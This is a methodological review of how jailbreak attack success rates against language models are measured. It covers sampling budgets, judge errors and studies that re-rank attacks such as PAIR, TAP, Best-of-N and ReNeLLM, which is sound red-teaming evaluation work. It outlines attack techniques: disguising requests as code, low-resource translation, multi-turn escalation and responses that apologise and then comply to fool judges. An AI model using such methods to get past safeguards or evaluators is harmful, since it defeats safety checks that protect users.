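Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know how future patients would fare, so they use each figure to estimate the survival rate in a wider population. If the trial measured survival after two years for the new treatment and three years for the standard one, the figures would estimate different quantities, and enrolling more patients wouldn't make them comparable.

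An attack success rate is an estimate in the same sense. Two rates are comparable if the quantities behind them are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate measures its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. They define the quantity with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

| Part of the threat model | What it specifies | What an experiment uses instead |
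|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which responses count as harmful | A judge |
| Goal distribution | Which harmful requests matter, and how often each occurs | A list of perhaps 100 requests |
| Conditions | The attacker's access, knowledge and resources | An attack with particular settings |

The attack budget is one of the conditions. It also affects the rule for combining several attempts into one result per goal. Suppose an attacker tries three templates on four goals:

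| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Template B | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Template C | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure |

Four of the 12 attempts succeed, or 33%. The best single template succeeds on 50% of the goals, and 75% of the goals have at least one template that succeeds. Researchers have published all three kinds of figure as success rates, sometimes using the same label for different kinds. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for success with any template, while another used it for success with the single best template.

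### The best of 392 responses against one

Their central example is a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues between GCG and Generation Exploitation. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples words. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31.

Huang and colleagues drew eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge checked only that one. GCG ran for 500 steps and then produced one response with its final suffix. Huang and colleagues' success rate of 0.89 therefore estimates how often the best of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds.

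If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent responses. The two scores therefore don't show that Generation Exploitation is more effective than GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search. That would equalise the number of responses, though GCG would still use far more computation.

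They also drew 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because more requests became slightly vulnerable. Repeated tries raise the success rate more when the same average chance of success is spread over more requests.

Repeated sampling also makes the baseline harder for new jailbreaks to beat. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline that sent the unaltered request once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak 0.88, while many of the other jailbreaks scored much lower, mostly below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unaltered, sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, and reached 0.83.

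The comparison between 0.83 and 0.88 is rough because the judges were similar but not identical. A temperature of 2.0 also makes a model's text more erratic, which could lead to more judging errors. Some of the requests weren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. Even so, a study that gives its attack 50 attempts should also give the plain request 50.

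### How judge errors grow with the budget

Suppose a judge recognises a share t of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. With one response per goal and a true success rate of α, the reported rate will on average be

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. Those figures imply the following error rates:

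| | Harmful responses recognised | Harmless responses flagged | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

These false positives build up over repeated tries. If the judge's errors are independent, this is how often it would record a success on a goal when every response is harmless:

| False positive rate | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 392 responses |
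|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Suppose that two attacks truly succeed on 20% of goals, one with a single response per goal and the other with 100. With a judge that catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured success rates would be about 21% for the first attack and 71% for the second.

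In practice, judging errors are rarely independent. A judge may misread one style of writing every time and almost never flag a plain refusal, so the table can indicate the risk but can't be used to correct a published rate. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends clearly distinguishing attacks that check one response from attacks that check many, with people screening the apparent successes where possible.

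Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B and scored the responses with three judges. With one response per request, none succeeded under any judge. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% under a search for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model given written criteria. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Repeated sampling did reveal real failures, but the rate under the phrase search was more than twice the rate found by hand.

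### How reliable are current judges?

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. One was a classifier that the developers of HarmBench had trained for this task. The others were small general-purpose models that Gao asked to grade the responses. The published results imply these figures:

| Judge | Responses counted as harmful | Success rate | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
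|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 270 | 45% | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 53% | 3% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36% | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8% | 83% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3% | 94% | 1% |

The success rate for the same responses would therefore range from 3% to 53%. Gao did not tune the grading instructions or test a leading closed model, so better general-purpose judges probably exist. But the HarmBench classifier is widely used, and a 16% false positive rate would be a serious problem for any attack that samples many responses.

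Gao also added harmless text around responses that the judges had correctly flagged. A single refusal sentence at the start changed the verdicts of the general-purpose models in 39% to 88% of cases, but almost never changed the classifier's. A model that apologises and then complies could therefore look much safer than it is under some judges. However, a short GCG search for a suffix to add to the response changed the classifier's verdict in 21 of 30 cases.

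Automated judges seem less accurate on responses produced by attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that the automated judge StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test, but only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1-8B's responses to plain requests.

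That drop is partly because the researchers left out every response StrongREJECT rated safe, including the obvious refusals that are easiest to judge. The result therefore doesn't mean that judges are near chance on all responses, but it does describe the cases that determine a reported success rate, because an attack with many attempts needs only one flagged response to be counted as a success.

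Schwinn and colleagues multiplied success rates by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The adjustment can overcorrect, because a goal with ten flagged responses may be a real success even if nine are false positives. Still, the comparison shows that judge errors can reverse a ranking as well as inflate success rates.

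A noisy judge sometimes leaves the ranking of attacks unchanged. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row before counting a success. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the order of the attacks stayed the same. However, the evaluation set had only ten requests, and repeated verdicts can agree and still be wrong, since a judge with no randomness repeats the same mistake every time.

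### Can researchers correct for the judge?

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula for the reported rate to estimate the true one:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{t-f}.$$

For the two models above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which both equal 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and shows how to calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. For a judge that recognises 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 30% of negative ones, the paper estimates that about 200 human labels would give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide when the reported rate is 30%.

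Researchers have to measure the error rates separately for each model. Correcting Model A's result with Model B's error rates would give (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 27%, and make Model A look almost twice as safe as Model B. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that sharing error rates between models can reverse a comparison. In a test on exam questions, the corrected figures indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

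The correction also applies to single responses. When a goal is scored on the best of 100 responses, researchers need to know how often the judge is wrong about the whole goal. The easiest way to find out is to have people check the flagged and unflagged responses for a sample of goals.

### Which results can be converted?

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues advise comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate. When neither matches, they consider a comparison meaningful only if one attack is better in every respect.

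Success rates measured at different budgets can sometimes be compared without converting them to a common budget. Suppose one attack reaches 60% within 10 calls and another reaches 50% within 100, on the same model and goals and with an accurate judge. Extra calls can't undo a success, so the first attack would have at least 60% after 100 calls, and the second had at most 50% after 10, which makes the first better at both budgets. If the attack with 100 calls had scored higher, the two rates would not show which attack was better.

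With a complete log, researchers can calculate the result for any smaller budget by counting the goals met by that point. When the responses are independent samples, they can use all of them for a more precise estimate. If c of n responses to a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of B includes at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{B}\bigg/\binom{n}{B}.$$

With 2 successes in 100 responses, the estimate for a budget of 10 is about 19%.

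The log must include every prompt, response and verdict in order. Nguyen and colleagues would also record failed calls, retries, stopping decisions, and calls to other models. Stopping decisions matter because an attack that stops at the first flagged response leaves no later responses to check if a stricter judge rejects that one. Cutting a run short can also be unfair to an attack that would have searched differently with a smaller budget. Few papers provide enough detail, and Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the existing logs were insufficient.

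| Results to compare | Is conversion possible? |
|---|---|
| 10 and 100 target calls, with full logs | Yes, by cutting the longer run to 10 calls |
| 10 and 100 target calls, with only the final rates | No |
| Different judges, with the responses saved | Yes, by judging all the responses again |
| Different lists of goals | Only for goals on both lists |
| Target calls and FLOPs | Yes, if the logs include token counts and model sizes |
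| Target calls and fine-tuning steps | No |
| Embedding radius and either target calls or fine-tuning steps | No |

Suppose one attack succeeds on 40% of goals within 100 calls to a hosted model, and another succeeds on 90% after 500 steps of fine-tuning an open-weight model. No number of calls is equivalent to 500 steps. The first attack searches for an input that makes a fixed model fail, while fine-tuning changes the model itself, after which many requests may succeed on the first call. Converting both budgets to dollars could help an attacker who has both options choose between them, but it wouldn't show which model has the stronger safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues' analysis excludes attacks that use a model's weights or fine-tuning because these need a different setup.

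An embedding radius is even harder to convert to a common unit, because an attacker who can alter the vectors can make a larger change with no extra effort. Researchers can still run all three tests on the same models and report the results separately. If one model does better than another on every test, it is more robust to these three attacks, and the budgets don't need to be converted.

Success rates from two papers may not be comparable even if the papers use the same budget and judge. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message, it was 47%. Small sets of goals add uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 goals, the 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 58%, so a score of 55% for another attack would not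 show that it was better.

### Does red teaming need comparable rates?

Many red teams only want to find out whether a system can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that this work needs no success rate. One confirmed harmful response proves that a failure exists, and developers can start fixing it however many attempts the attack took. The number of attempts still helps them decide how urgent the fix is.

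Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues consider the broader objection that research can progress with flawed measurements. Image generation improved rapidly even though its standard metrics were biased and sometimes disagreed with human viewers. They also acknowledge that automated judges are the only practical option at a large scale. These points are a reasonable defence of using imperfect success rates to look for promising ideas, especially when the differences are large, but they give weaker support to claims that one attack beats another by a few points or that a model has become safer.

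Red teams can also end up comparing models without reporting an attack success rate. If a developer finds 12 failures in one version of a model and 5 in the next, the new version may be safer, or the testers may have spent less time on it.

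## What happens to rankings when attacks get equal budgets?

Researchers can compare attacks by rerunning them all under one limit instead of relying on published success rates. Three studies from 2026 did this, and in each the ranking of the attacks changed with the budget or the judge. But an equal limit on target calls doesn't account for much of the effort behind an attack, including tuning it.

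### Eleven attacks with up to 100 target calls

He and colleagues limited each of 11 attacks to 100 target calls per request. Refusals, blocked responses and exploratory calls all counted towards the limit. Three of the attacks use fixed templates, seven use a language model to write or revise the prompts, and the last is Best-of-N. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o.

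One of the seven, TAP, grows a branching tree of prompts and drops the weak branches. On Llama 3.1-8B, it succeeded on 60.5% of 200 HarmBench requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N had overtaken it, by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's early lead amounts to 34 requests, but Best-of-N's later lead is only nine, which could be chance. The same reversal appears in the averages across all five targets on a second set of 100 requests, given here as success rates in per cent:

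| Target calls | Best-of-N | TAP | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 27.2 | 36.4 | 24.4 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| 100 | 78.6 | 71.6 | 77.2 | 54.4 |

Among the eight attacks that search for prompts, PAIR ranked last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, led at every limit, with 40.4% at one call and 99.4% at 100.

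The averages also depend on which models are in the test. With 100 calls on the HarmBench requests, TAP beat Best-of-N 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o but lost 22.5% to 71.0% on the larger gpt-oss model.

To check how much the choice of requests mattered, He and colleagues resampled them 2,000 times for two of the targets. The curves kept their general shape, though some attacks' confidence intervals overlapped. They did not rerun the attacks, so the intervals don't account for randomness in the searches.

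A shared limit can also put an attack at a disadvantage. The listed settings for PAIR allow up to 100 successive revisions, each based on the last response, whereas its inventors preferred many short runs.

### Simple attacks do well, at least on older models

CodeAttack disguises requests as programming tasks and has only eight templates. Trying each template once succeeded on an average of 90.7% of the HarmBench requests. Even with 100 calls, only one of the seven attacks driven by a language model, ReNeLLM, did better. Best-of-N, which uses no attacker model, averaged 81.3%. But not every simple attack did well. DeepInception, another set of eight templates, averaged 24.1%.

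The simple attacks did much worse in a second test on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a limit of 20 calls. CodeAttack averaged 18% and Best-of-N 7%, while TAP and ReNeLLM averaged about 35%. The lower limit hurts Best-of-N, which gains steadily from more calls, but it doesn't explain CodeAttack's result, because 20 calls are enough for all eight templates. A stricter judge probably accounts for some of the drop. Newer models may also be more resistant to well-known templates.

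### Saving target calls by using another model

ReNeLLM needs few target calls because it does most of its work before calling the target. A filter model must confirm that a rewritten request still asks for something harmful, so ReNeLLM can rewrite a request up to ten times before sending it. For each attack, the table shows the smallest limit on target calls at which it reached a given success rate on Llama 3.1-8B, and the average number of calls it made to the attacker's own model.

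| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Attacker calls | Target calls for 90% | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | Not reached | – |

No attack in the table uses both the fewest target calls and the fewest attacker calls. PAIR makes one attacker call for each target call, so at 60% it averaged about seven of each. ReNeLLM used about six fewer target calls but about ten more attacker calls. It is therefore the better choice if avoiding one target call is worth more than about 1.7 attacker calls, which is likely when each target call risks the loss of an account. This comparison slightly favors ReNeLLM because neither count includes calls to its filter model.

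The attacker model also affects the ranking, so giving two attacks the same number of calls doesn't make them equal if one calls a better model. On the second set of requests, Rainbow Teaming beat TAP by 77.2% to 71.6% when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the prompts, but TAP led by 68.8% to 66.4% when Mistral-7B wrote them.

### Conversations with 50 exchanges or 10

He et al. did not cover attacks that unfold over a conversation. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei et al. (2026) compared five of these on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using 159 HarmBench requests. They first ran each attack with settings based on its original paper and up to 50 exchanges (one prompt and one response each). They then allowed only 10 exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

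ActorBreaker, which builds conversations around people or things connected with the harmful topic, had the largest drop in success rate, at 20 to 36 percentage points depending on the model. XTeaming, which plans personas and strategies in advance, lost 16 to 31 points, and Chain of Attack (CoA) lost 12 to 35. Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) lost at most 7.5 points. Crescendo, which steers a harmless conversation gradually towards the harmful request, changed by between −3.2 and +5.0 points. A smaller budget shouldn't help an attack, so the 5-point gain is probably noise and gives a rough idea of how much these results vary.

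The losses make sense because ActorBreaker normally tries five starting points and XTeaming tries ten, but the restricted version allowed only one. The researchers reduced exchanges and restarts together, so the losses don't measure the effect of the number of exchanges alone.

The attacks had also used different judges. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated a second success rate that required three judges to agree. These are the averages across the four models, in per cent:

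| Attack | Own judge, 50 exchanges | Own judge, 10 | Three judges, 50 exchanges | Three judges, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 88.7 | 68.4 | 38.9 | 32.7 |
| FITD | 85.9 | 81.5 | 19.5 | 19.2 |
| XTeaming | 77.8 | 54.5 | 62.3 | 45.8 |
| Crescendo | 57.9 | 58.8 | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0 | 23.8 | 34.0 | 16.7 |

The top two attacks in the first column rank third and fourth in the last. Almost all of FITD's drop comes from the judge rather than the budget. The order of XTeaming and Crescendo depends on the budget. Under three judges, XTeaming was ahead on all four models with 50 exchanges, but Crescendo was ahead on three of the four with 10. The three-judge figures may be unfair to attacks that use lenient judges, because those attacks can stop too early.

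Ten exchanges may not always have meant ten calls to the target model, either. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed a step from FITD because it made calls to the target that the framework did not normally count.

### A 32-point lead that became a 50-point deficit

Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B. An attack that repeatedly rephrases the request succeeded on 64% of 50 requests, and DeepInception succeeded on 32%. But rephrasing had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had a single response. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses and cut rephrasing to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rephrasing on 16%. The cut removed four of rephrasing's five starting points as well as most of its responses, so the experiment can't show which loss mattered more.

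Changing the judge had an even greater effect on an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, it succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases according to a search for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to a language model with written criteria. It ranked first of eight attacks under the phrase search and last under the other judge. Of the 50 final responses from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

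Repeating the plain request also beat all eight attacks on Llama 2-7B. Under the language-model judge, 100 tries of the unaltered request reached a 50% success rate, while none of the attacks, which used between one and 25 responses per request, exceeded 30%.

The samples are small, and Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment once, without significance tests. Differences of 32 and 50 points are unlikely to come only from the choice of 50 requests, but a single run can't show how much they would vary between runs. The only independent check of the language-model judge's accuracy was an informal review by hand.

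### How many settings did the researchers try?

Researchers often run an attack with several settings and report the best result. The number of settings is a tuning budget, and they rarely report it beside the success rate. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) used 100 HarmBench requests to measure its effect. They ran PAIR with three templates and one to three rounds, for nine settings. They also ran 36 settings of bijection learning, which teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code. The last three columns are success rates in per cent.

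| Attack and target | Settings | Average setting | Best setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7 | 69 | 88 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6 | 75 | 93 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9 | 81 | 100 |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1 | 52 | 85 |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7 | 17 | 43 |

Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three rates, along with a measure of how far the best setting stands above the average:

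$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{average ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) is 0.425 for PAIR on Mistral, but the value depends on which settings are averaged. Six of PAIR's nine settings stop after one or two rounds. With only the three-round settings, the average is 59% and the VSM falls to 0.145. Researchers could therefore make an attack look more or less sensitive by adding poor settings or leaving them out.

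The last column of the table also reflects unequal budgets, since trying all 36 settings takes 36 target calls per request and the best setting takes one. PAIR allows a fairer comparison, because three templates with one round each and the best template with three rounds both use up to three calls. At that budget, staying with the best template worked better, succeeding on 69% of requests against 48% on Mistral and 75% against 66% on the Qwen model.

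Maple and colleagues considered the objection that an attack's best setting is the right one to report, because it shows what an attacker can do. They agreed that the result for that setting should be reported, with the other figures beside it. The objection is strong for an attacker who can copy a published setting and skip the tuning, but weaker for a comparison between attacks, because an attack whose best result is picked from 36 settings has an advantage over one run only with its defaults.

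Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also inflates its score. Suppose 36 settings all have a true success rate of 50%. If their results on 100 requests vary independently, the best will score around 60% by luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the setting on one group of requests and reporting its success rate on another. The gap between 16% and 81% for bijection learning is far too large to come from this kind of luck.

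### What equal target calls leave out

Calls to the target model vary in length. In *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), PAIR used about 350 tokens per query on Vicuna, while an attack that combines a written template with random search used about 1,500. In a conversation, the model also processes the earlier turns again with every new prompt, so ten exchanges usually involve many more tokens than ten separate requests.

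Queries spent developing an attack are harder to count. The random-search attack needed an average of only two queries on Vicuna, but Chao and colleagues noted that this excluded the queries used to develop its template and starting suffix. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports 14 queries during evaluation and, separately, 82 while the system was adding attacks to its collection. Competing systems needed thousands of queries when development was included.

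### Do the standard benchmarks fix a budget?

The two best-known benchmarks do not give attacks equal resources. *HarmBench* (2024) aimed to replace the separate test procedures that had made papers hard to compare. JailbreakBench fixes 100 harmful requests, the judge and the way the target generates its responses, but it does not limit an attack's settings or the length of its suffixes. Its tables give the average queries and tokens beside each success rate, so readers can see how much the attacks' resource use differs. In August 2026, He and colleagues still listed both benchmarks among those that standardise the requests and the judge but not the attacker's resources.

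A newer benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), does fix the budget, at the minimum of one prompt and one response with no adaptation. It tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests and reported results for 11 attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to an average of 18.65% across the attacks. Someone who tried all 11 attacks on the same request would probably succeed more often. The fixed budget makes models easy to compare, but it doesn't measure how they hold up against someone who keeps trying.

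*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the method behind FAR.AI's ranking, fixes the level of success instead and measures the cost of reaching it. Its attacker works through a list of candidate jailbreaks, screens each one cheaply and spends more on confirming those that look promising. A model's score is the expected amount, in dollars, that the attacker spends before finding a jailbreak that works on a set share of requests. This avoids an arbitrary limit on calls and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The score still depends on which jailbreaks are on the list, and it leaves out the work of inventing them because it is calculated from token use and API prices.

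### Would better reporting solve the problem?

Plotting attack success against the number of target calls is probably the most useful improvement for the effort involved. It needs no extra calls, and it would have shown that TAP and Best-of-N swap ranks as the budget grows. But a shortened run can still be unfair to an attack that needs different settings at a smaller budget, and judge errors still accumulate as the number of calls increases.

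Reporting several resources side by side avoids converting them all into FLOPs or dollars, but it often leaves no overall winner, as with ReNeLLM and PAIR. Two separate counts are still more useful than one combined score to a reader with a particular attacker in mind, because the reader can apply that attacker's own prices.

Complete logs would help most, because other researchers could reanalyse the runs. But even Nguyen and colleagues, who listed the records to keep, did not document saved histories of their own attempts. Publishing logs also lets developers train models on the attacks. Chao and colleagues gave this as a reason to release their prompts and responses for reuse, also arguing that most of the attack code was already public. MLCommons withholds its attacks because such training could raise a model's score without making the model safer in general. It keeps the full records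 for authorised reviewers, which allows checks on the published figures but not the open reanalysis that comparisons between papers need.
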